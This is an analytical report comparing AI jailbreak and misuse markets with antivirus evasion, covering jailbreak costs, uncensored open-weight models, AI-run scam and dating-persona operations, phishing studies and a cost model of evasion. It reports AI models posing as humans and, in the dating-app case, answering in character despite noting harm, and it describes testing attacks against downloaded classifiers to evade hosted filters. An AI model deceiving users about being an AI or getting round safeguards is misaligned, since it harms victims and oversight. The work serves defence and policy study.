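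This is still far from the automatic sharing that VirusTotal provides to antivirus companies. A jailbreak is more awkward to share than a file, because the evidence may include a customer's conversation or dangerous instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited period. They model it on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

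### How long experts need

Researchers have still published attacks that defeat strong classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed fortyfold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute's latest figures on expert time cover models released up to October 2025, so they predate Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

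A fortyfold increase from ten minutes is just under seven hours, or about one working day. That would deter someone who was only curious, but not a criminal group that expected to use the jailbreak for weeks or sell it. Anthropic's bounty testers averaged 27 hours for each universal jailbreak of the original design. The difference may reflect the experts' skill and tools as well as the systems they attacked.

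The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the company and the request. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. Companies had concentrated on a limited set of dangerous requests, and jailbreaks for other requests could take closer to ten minutes. A model can therefore do well in its developer's safety tests and still produce an alarming response that someone posts on social media the same day.

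*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. The estimate is $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

That is a minimum for one method. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI expects skilled attackers to find many more weaknesses than its toolkit did.

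Malware has to get past the antivirus product its victim has installed, but someone seeking forbidden help from an AI can choose which model to ask. Anthropic's classifiers are therefore most useful where Claude could give help that less protected models can't. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who tries several models may be noticed before finding a weak one. That depends on each company monitoring for such attempts, and a company that ignores reports of universal jailbreaks may not monitor closely.

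### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model, but he set no end date for the release pause.

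The decision doesn't necessarily mean the classifiers had become worse, because the same success rate matters more when a jailbreak gives access to a more capable model. The published trials also concentrated on weapons, where Anthropic can define fairly narrowly what to block. Cybersecurity is harder because, as with verified access, the same request can come from a criminal or somebody paid to protect the system.

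*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim of the pause as keeping safety and security measures in step with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's responsible practices can encourage others to adopt them, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow such practices. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to be careful, because it lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales after a reported jailbreak.

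Anthropic can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, because it supplies the capability it is trying to protect. Antivirus makers never had this option, because criminals supplied their own malware and would have released it whether or not the detectors were ready. Holding a model back also makes honest customers wait, and it protects the public only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere.

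## Open-weight models without safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and remove or avoid its safeguards. The developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. Someone who wants help that a guarded AI model's safeguards block can use an open-weight model instead, if one is good enough for the job. Malware authors never had this option, because the antivirus product they had to evade was running on the victim's computer.

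### Counting uncensored models

An uncensored model lacks safeguards, either because its developer never added any or because somebody later removed them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of these models. The researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which held about 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all one after another would have taken more than 13 years.

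The researchers searched for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, which gave them 17,104 candidates. Many Hugging Face pages list the older models and training data that a model came from, and the researchers used these lists to link models and datasets into a network. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models and 1,218 with safeguards, then trained a program to classify the rest by their connections. For example, a model made by training an uncensored model on harmful answers is probably uncensored too. In cross-validation, the program classified about 99% of the labelled models correctly.

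One study identified 11,598 uncensored models, which were two-thirds of the candidates but less than 2% of the models on the site. The researchers then gave 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for the models with safeguards. For malware requests the figures were 89% and 30%, and for fraud requests 79% and 25%.

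These figures measure how readily the models answered. AI graders rated how harmful the answers were, but the researchers did not check whether the malware ran or whether the scams would fool anyone. *Malla* had found that much of the code from criminal chatbots did not compile.

The total of 11,598 also overstates the variety of the supply, because 8,647 of the models are compressed versions of others, made to run in less memory. Without them, about 2,950 remain. Downloads are a poor guide to criminal use. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of roughly 179 million downloads. The most popular, with 20 million, is a general-purpose model that Mistral released without moderation, and many of the people who downloaded it were presumably building ordinary products. Only 413 of the uncensored models are advertised as helping with attacks on computer systems, while 3,446 are advertised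 for erotic role-play.

Still, the supply is growing and would be hard to remove. The number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face mostly relies on users to report them. A third of those in the study had also spread to five other sites, and even if every site deleted them, people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. Deleting a model from a website therefore achieves much less than seizing a service such as AVCheck.

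### What forum members did with them

Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Of these, 20 advertised products such as WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a private substitute for those products, and one member posted a script for doing so. Forum members recommended 60 different models.

The search relied on model names, so it would have missed any seller who kept their model's name secret, as many do. The listings also don't show how many readers followed the instructions or what they did with the results.

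Outside the forums, the researchers found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, ten of which offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also offered closed models or models with safeguards. On Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, the more expensive subscriptions included more powerful models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. So even a business that attracted users mainly by its lack of restrictions could charge more for a better model with some restrictions.

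### Luciferus

On 24 August 2026, Sophos found an advertisement on the forum Exploit for Luciferus, a chatbot that the seller offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed to have a model of their own with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Sophos could not confirm this, according to Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*. It thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, a family of downloadable models from Alibaba. (Kriminal.ai's seller had made a similar claim.)

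The forum advertisement listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month. Luciferus's website listed three plans under other names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos did not explain the difference, but each website price is about 37% below the corresponding forum price, so the website prices may be discounted. The advertisement also offered a private model trained on the buyer's data, priced according to the buyer's needs.

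Sophos used Luciferus's cheapest plan to request a simple remote-access trojan. Luciferus replied with an explanation in Russian, followed by source code. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows only that Luciferus will answer such a request.

Sophos considers Luciferus more stable than a service based on a jailbreak. Its seller does not have to find a new jailbreak every week or replace banned accounts. A developer also cannot end the service by retiring the model, which is how three of the chatbots in *Malla* ended. The seller mainly needs computers to run the model on and a newer model from time to time.

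Customers give up some privacy for this convenience, because the seller can keep their requests and police could later seize the records, as they did at AVCheck. Someone who runs the same model on their own computer avoids that risk and pays no subscription. Rapid7 argues that packaging and access define this market more than any new technology, and Luciferus fits that description if it only sells access to Qwen.

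### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

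That figure depends partly on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will grow daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, reports an average gap of four months since January 2026.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two older open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests,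 so Epoch AI's higher figure does not mean that the gap has started to widen again.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make some open-weight models look better than they are.

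Raschka's three months would be a particularly bad guide to hacking, because Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This should last better than training a model to refuse, which leaves the ability in place for anyone who removes the refusals. With its refusals removed, K3.1 Pro is still worse at exploits. Someone might be able to train the ability back in, but that would probably take much more skill and data than removing refusals.

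Attackers could also use the previous version. When UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI institutes, tested Kimi K3, it helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it still performed "significantly below" the newest models on such work.

### Which crimes need the newest model

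For routine phishing, a gap of six months hardly matters. A model released years ago can write a polite letter in good English that claims to be from a bank. The letter is short and the scammer can check it before sending, so using a somewhat worse model means a little extra editing at most. The same is true of translating messages or writing the text for a fake shop. A jailbreak for a new commercial model is almost no help with this work.

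Open-weight models can now do some much harder jobs too. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker who works out what the fix repairs can attack users in the meantime. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. *Malla* found that none of the 50 exploits that criminal chatbots wrote in 2023 worked. The price of the Firefox exploits would deter a casual attacker, but not a group that expected to infect thousands of computers.

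Anthropic also examined GLM-5.3 and found its safeguards weak, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in saying this, but a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview is roughly in line with the independent estimates. AISI had reported Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, five months before Ahmed's article.

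AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from a few months earlier, failed every time. AISI tested the Astra models with their cybersecurity safeguards off, so a criminal would need a very good jailbreak to get the same help from the public versions. With an open-weight model of similar ability, the criminal wouldn't need a jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra was already public in October 2026, so if open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, one of similar ability could appear by about May 2027.

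### What is left for jailbreak sellers

The security company ReliaQuest finds that most criminals on the forums it reviewed jailbreak commercial models or switch to uncensored open-weight ones rather than trying to build their own AI hacking platforms. They do this because using what already exists is cheaper, faster and more reliable.

Many attackers have not switched to open-weight models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, August 2026) analysed records of prompts that Cisco Talos had collected from the machines of attackers using programs such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The records come from machines that had these programs, so they can't show what share of criminals prefer commercial models. But they do show that some attackers accept the risk of the model's developer seeing their work, even though they could avoid it by running a model themselves.

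One likely reason is hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly 90 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. At the same compression, Luciferus's claimed 120 billion parameters would need 60 gigabytes, and a small model with 7 billion would need 3.5. So a criminal can run a small model at home, but has to rent or steal powerful computers to run the best ones. A rental company has payment records and may notice a stolen card, although it may never look at what the model does. Groups that run their own models on hacked cloud servers avoid payment checks too, until the victim notices the intrusion.

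Prices don't yet show that uncensored models are driving jailbreak services out of business. Luciferus's published plans cost $22 to $75 a month, while Kriminal.ai, which uses a jailbroken Grok, charges $12.99 to $99. Luciferus should be able to charge more if customers care mainly about stability, and Kriminal.ai should if they care mainly about having the best model. The similar prices suggest that many customers are paying for convenience and may not know which kind of model they are getting.

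Uncensored models probably take the customers with the simplest needs first, many of whom never needed a jailbreak. The remaining demand should come from people who want something that only the newest models can do. A single jailbreak usually stops working long before open-weight models catch up, so the lag between commercial and open-weight models matters more to a seller who keeps supplying new jailbreaks. Every few months, that seller's customers can get the same help from a downloadable model, and the seller has to get past the safeguards of a newer commercial one.

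### Testing against a downloaded safeguard

Some safeguards are downloadable too. Lin and colleagues recommend that AI service operators use guardrail models such as Llama Guard, which classifies requests and answers. An attacker can download the same model and test against it privately as often as they like, much as malware authors did with pirated antivirus engines.

How much the attacker learns depends on what the target uses. If a small company protects its customer-service chatbot with an unmodified copy of the classifier, the attacker can test attacks on an identical copy. The company can make those tests less reliable by retraining its classifier or changing the cut-off, but it then has to check that it isn't blocking its customers.

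Getting past a downloaded classifier is much weaker evidence that an attack will work on a large provider's hosted system. Nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of its classifiers, for example, and the company can change their cut-offs without notice. An attacker also can't test account enforcement with a local classifier, because it has no record of the account's earlier requests.

Private testing can still help an attacker if the downloaded and hosted classifiers tend to miss the same things. Suppose one in 100 of the attacker's drafts would get past the hosted classifier, but one in ten of the drafts that pass the downloaded classifier would. Testing privately first would cut the average number of hosted attempts needed for a success from 100 to ten. The provider would then have fewer attempts to learn from and less chance of connecting the attacker's accounts. If the two classifiers' mistakes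 were unrelated, private testing would not reduce the number of hosted attempts needed.

A disguised request that passes the downloaded classifier may still get a poor answer from the hosted model, because the disguise can make the answer worse. An attacker who has only the classifier can't measure that loss without sending the disguised request to the hosted model.

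## Scams tuned against filters and victims

A scammer who uses AI faces three barriers. The model may refuse to help, though scammers rarely need a jailbreak to get a phishing email or love letter written. The scammer must then get past automated filters, which screen emails, advertisements, apps and accounts, and persuade the victim to click, reply or pay.

### What a scammer learns at each barrier

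The model returns either the text or a refusal within seconds. This feedback is a poor predictor of whether the scam will work, because a letter the model writes may still fool nobody.

A filter may block a message without telling the sender, but a scammer can check by sending it to their own account. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this in their research for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They wanted ordinary spam for a comparison group, but many email programs blocked the spam they first chose, so they toned it down until every program they tested accepted it. Malware authors revise files in the same way until they pass antivirus scans, and Scan4You's blocklist checks let customers test domains. A message that passes may still be blocked later, because a filter may learn to recognise the campaign's sender names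 or domains.

Victims take longer than filters to respond, from hours for a click to weeks or months for a large payment, but their responses measure what the scammer wants. Replies help even when no money follows, since they can reveal doubts or savings. Response rates also vary by chance. If 4% of recipients click on one version of an email and 10% on another, each version would have to reach nearly 300 people for the scammer to have a good chance of noticing the difference. A filter that blocks most copies therefore slows the scammer's learning as well as protecting recipients.

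### Scam networks on ChatGPT

OpenAI has banned many accounts belonging to scam networks. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes groups that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that banned operators were generally adding AI to methods they already had, and that more of them seemed to be using several companies' models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a fuller account of two networks, both very likely in Cambodia. One, which OpenAI calls Date Bait, posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. It bought social media advertisements that led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. There, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". The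 scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each target in a final demand.

The other network, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. It invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the losses, forged a bar association membership card and set up a copy of the FBI's complaints site. The supposed lawyers said they would charge nothing until the client had the money back, then asked for fees and deposits in advance. The FBI and at least one real law firm issued public warnings.

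The False Witness scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation. A model asked to translate a lawyer's letter has little reason to refuse, because honest people make the same request and nothing in the letter shows that the lawyer doesn't exist.

A third network, in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The two companies could see different parts of the scam because the network drafted or translated messages in ChatGPT and sent them to its targets on services such as WhatsApp. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people writing the messages may have been trafficking victims.

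OpenAI's evidence is mainly what the scammers typed. It suggests that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month and may have been taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the payments or the losses, and workers may have exaggerated their results to supervisors. OpenAI also converts one letter's demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, though it was worth about $1,200 at early-2026 exchange rates.

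It is also unclear how much AI contributed. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement in Date Bait. If so, closing the network's advertising accounts might have hurt it more than closing its ChatGPT accounts.

### Dating apps with 4,700 AI personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, which is roughly two a second and an average of at most about 94 per person.

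The apps limited how much users could message and match, then sold them coins to continue. The studio therefore earned money by keeping conversations going, without having to persuade anyone to hand over their savings. Anthropic (2025) had already reported a related scheme, a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

The studio had prepared for all three barriers. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the deception and the charges weren't visible in any conversation. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when a user mentioned serious illness or distress, but still answered in character.

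To get into the app stores, the studio hid some features during review and disguised the connections between its apps. To reassure users, it recruited real people as gig workers, who made up about a quarter of the profiles and handled video calls and social media follows. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Scan4You's alerts had given malware authors a similar warning.

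Anthropic banned the accounts and informed Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It has not published how much users spent, so its figures measure activity rather than losses. The ban may not last, because the studio bought its access through resellers. Anthropic describes a platform for biology researchers that also used resellers and regained access within days of a ban.

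### Click rates for AI-written phishing

Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person or small group. Writing it for thousands of people used to take too much work. Heiding and colleagues compared AI-written spear phishing with emails from human experts and with generic phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on a much larger scale. The table gives the share of people who clicked a link.

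| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 101 | 7,741 |
| Generic phishing, not written by AI | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic phishing, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing by human experts | 54% | 24.2% |
| Spear phishing by AI | 54% | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing by AI, with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for AI spear-phishing, but they divide by all emails sent. The table divides by delivered emails, as Czybik and colleagues do for the other groups.

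Heiding and colleagues recruited most of their participants around universities, asked for their affiliation and field of work, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The AI tool then searched the web for more about each person. With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be from 35% to 70%. The study is good evidence that personalized emails get more clicks than generic ones, but it is too small to show that AI matches a human expert.

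Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to the staff of a German university, who knew that an exercise was coming. Small AI models running on the researchers' own computer wrote some of the emails, and an expert with seven minutes per email wrote others. Both had only the staff's email addresses to work from. The expert got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI, though better models might have done better.

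The paper's headline finding, that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, may be overstated. The researchers could personalise emails only for people they found online, and most of the generic emails went to people they could not find. They also sent generic emails to some people they had found, in groups of about 100. Those groups clicked on the AI's generic email about 6.8% of the time on average. Compared with that rate, personalisation raised clicks by about half. This estimate is less precise because the groups were smaller, but it compares more similar people.

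The low cost is harder to dispute. Generating 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or three cents per email and 29 cents per click. The expert needed about 29 minutes per click. At those rates, the AI costs less per click than an expert paid more than 60 cents an hour.

In another university experiment, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, researchers sent AI-written and human-written emails to about 9,000 employees. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, it showed that AI-written emails can be as effective as human-written ones. Reuters and Heiding sent nine AI-written emails to 108 older American volunteers. Carrier Management (2025) reports that about 11% clicked, but the test was not designed to compare chatbots.

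Clicks don't measure losses directly, since a person who clicks may still close the page without entering a password. Surveys are an even less direct measure. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of how people judge such emails, warns that researchers should keep these judgments separate from behaviour in the field. The same warning applies to *Malla*, which asked participants to spot phishing.

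### A week of messages from an AI partner

Relationship scams take weeks of conversation, so they need many workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams that lead to fake investments, mostly survivors of trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found targets and won their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

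The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT daily. Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they told workers to avoid Chinese models. The researchers heard of no operation that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying per message for a model.

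To test whether AI could do the workers' job, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so when the AI asked, and four when the human asked. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

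The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so they may have been less persuasive than experienced scammers. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, which could also account for some of the gap. The difference in trust is better evidence, because the volunteers rated both partners on the same scales. But they had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study can't show whether the AI would have held the attention of strangers. Installing a free app is also much less risky than investing one's savings.

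Some volunteers suspected the AI, and one asked it directly, but nearly all of them ended up believing it was human. The researchers then put five versions of the question to Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 times each. All three had instructions to pose as a person, and none ever disclosed that it was an AI. The researchers reported this to the developers in August 2025. Eight months later, the Chinese studio's personas were still posing as people.

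### Friendly messages and automated filters

Gressel and colleagues also generated 250 conversations for each of several kinds of scam and ran them through three moderation tools. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the fake tax demands and 75.6% of the online shopping scams, both of which involve threats or strange requests for payment. It flagged only 2% of the romance scams, all for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, but these flags were also mistakes, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment.

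OpenAI's tool and Google's Perspective also missed every tax and shopping scam, but both tools mainly look for abuse and harmful speech. The researchers recommend examining whole conversations for warning signs, such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. A messaging service that can read the messages could do this. An AI company might never see the talk of investments, because a human usually takes over before then.

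Ordinary email filters had similar trouble with Czybik and colleagues' phishing. The main experiment deliberately bypassed the university's filter to measure how people responded. When the researchers ran their emails through the filter, it flagged one of 3,949. They point out that the reused sender names would have given the campaign away, but somebody would first have had to notice it.

A language model may do better. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious a set of emails looked, it caught 353 of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate emails would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right, and someone who received 50 legitimate emails a day would lose five of them on average.

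How well AI filters work also depends on how their owners set them up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that decide what to do with incoming email, and found that some could miss more than 97% of phishing under certain instructions. This is a worst case, because the researchers had searched for instructions that would make the agents fail. But the instructions were otherwise valid, so a company could weaken its own filter without realising it.

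A filter cannot classify a page it does not receive. An Iranian group that Anthropic banned designed web pages that served malicious content only to its intended targets, so a scanner visiting from elsewhere would presumably have found nothing wrong. The dating apps' hidden features worked on the same principle. Improving the classifier does not help much here unless the reviewer can also see what a real customer sees.

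### How far the comparison with malware holds

AI can automate testing malware against security products, as well as testing scams against filters. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt it until they no longer did. This testing has a clear stopping point because malware that runs undetected can start stealing data, whereas a phishing email that reaches the inbox still has to persuade someone.

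Scammers therefore have less use for a private testing service like Scan4You. Testing malware on real victims can expose it to antivirus companies, but a scammer can try another version of an email for three cents and learn from the people who respond. Date Bait could see from its tracking links which advertisements brought in men, and from its daily reports which men were likely to pay more.

Refusals are also harder to justify for scams. Heiding and colleagues argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Most of the models they tested refused when asked openly for phishing, but wrote the same kind of email when the request sounded neutral. Claude similarly refused nine of the Iranian group's ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the group split the work into small web-design tasks. A model strict enough to refuse those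 tasks would also refuse many honest web designers.

Account enforcement has less of this problem, because scammers can give themselves away elsewhere. Some of Date Bait's workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Losing accounts can also cost scammers more than rewriting messages. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media or dating profile, enough to generate more than 2,000 personalised emails.

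A developer could more easily defend a rule that its models must tell the truth when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, except in fiction the user has knowingly chosen. Few honest businesses need a chatbot that lies about this. The dating studio could have got around this rule by passing the question to a gig worker or switching to an open-weight model, but running 4,700 personas that way would have required many more workers or a good deal of its own computing power.

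## The costs of evasion in the two markets

A short formula can describe what evasion costs malware authors and people who jailbreak AI models. It leaves out a good deal, but it shows which of the attacker's costs a defender can raise, and by how much.

### The cost of a bypass

Suppose an attacker tests one version after another until one gets through. The average cost of a success is

*C* = *n* × (*f* + *q* × *L*)

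and the cost per day is *c* = *C* ÷ *T*, where

- *n* is the average number of tests needed for one success
- *f* is the fee for each test
- *q* is the chance that a test exposes the attacker
- *L* is the loss, in dollars, from each exposure
- *T* is the number of days the success lasts.

Evasion is worth paying for if it brings in more than *c* a day beyond what the attacker could earn without it. Someone who wants a jailbreak may be able to use an open-weight model instead.

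*L* can range from the price of a new account to a prison sentence. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million adds $1 to the cost of a test, more than six times what Scan4You charged for a single scan. Attackers who ignore such risks will test more than the formula predicts.

### An antivirus example

Scan4You charged malware authors 15 cents a scan. This example assumes that an author needs ten scans to get a clean result. Caballero and colleagues found that criminals typically replaced the files of the most common malware families about every three days, so *T* is three. If the scanner keeps the files secret, then *q* is zero, *C* is $1.50 and *c* is 50 cents a day.

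VirusTotal charges nothing, but it shares files with antivirus companies, so *q* is 1. If each exposed file costs $20 to replace, which was HeartCrypt's price for disguising one, ten tests cost $200, or $67 a day. The $20 is probably too high for a draft that antivirus products already detect, since its author would have discarded it anyway. But VirusTotal would be the cheaper choice only if replacing a file cost less than about 15 cents.

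### A hosted-model example

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's rankings, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on at least 40 harmful requests. Of these jailbreaks, 18 worked on at least 75% of the requests in one or more fields, such as chemistry or hacking. That works out to at least 2,200 requests per successful jailbreak. Each success cost an average of $278, or at most about 13 cents a request.

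Their calculation leaves out the cost of replacing closed accounts. If, as assumed for Anthropic's trials, the developer closes an account after every 50 requests (so *q* is 2%) and a new one costs $4, the attacker uses up 44 accounts. This adds $176 and brings *C* to $454. If the jailbreak lasts a week, the longest that forum members usually reported, *c* is $65 a day.

The true cost would be higher for most attackers, because Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The cost of bans is also a guess. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure it. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their results. The developer bases the penalty on how long a second group of testers takes to get around the identity checks.

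### More exposure or faster repair

The table shows the attacker's cost per day when exposure or the lifetime of a success changes.

| | Success lasts 3 days (antivirus) or 7 days (hosted model) | Success lasts 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus, no exposure | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Antivirus, one test in ten exposes a $20 disguise | $7.17 | $21.50 |
| Hosted model, no bans | $40 | $278 |
| Hosted model, a $4 account lost every 50 requests | $65 | $454 |
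| Hosted model, a $100 account lost every 50 requests | $668 | $4,678 |

Halving the time a successful evasion keeps working always doubles the daily cost. The effect of exposure depends on how much a test already costs. In the antivirus example, tests are almost free, so exposing one in ten raises the daily cost 14-fold, far more than repairing within a day does. In the hosted example, where accounts cost $4, bans raise the daily cost by only 63%, much less than repairing within a day does. Bans become the stronger defence if each new account costs $100, which is about the most that scam operations paid for the identity documents behind a profile.

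Antivirus makers had a lot to gain from seeing attackers' tests. The developer of a hosted model already sees those tests and gains more from fixing weaknesses quickly, unless it can make accounts expensive to replace.

Quick repairs help less if they are narrow. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, while the methods behind them still work in a new form. If a developer makes repairs every day but each new jailbreak takes only a tenth as many tests as a full search, the attacker pays $45 a day. That is less than the $65 a day that a full search every week would cost.

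Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how much broad repairs help. In their example, a defender finds one attack at random each round and makes a repair that blocks it. If there are 1,000 attacks and each repair blocks only one, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds.

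They also model how an attacker responds to the defender's choices. The defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses before the attacker does and how fast to repair them after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold, which is higher for attackers who gain more from success or search more efficiently.

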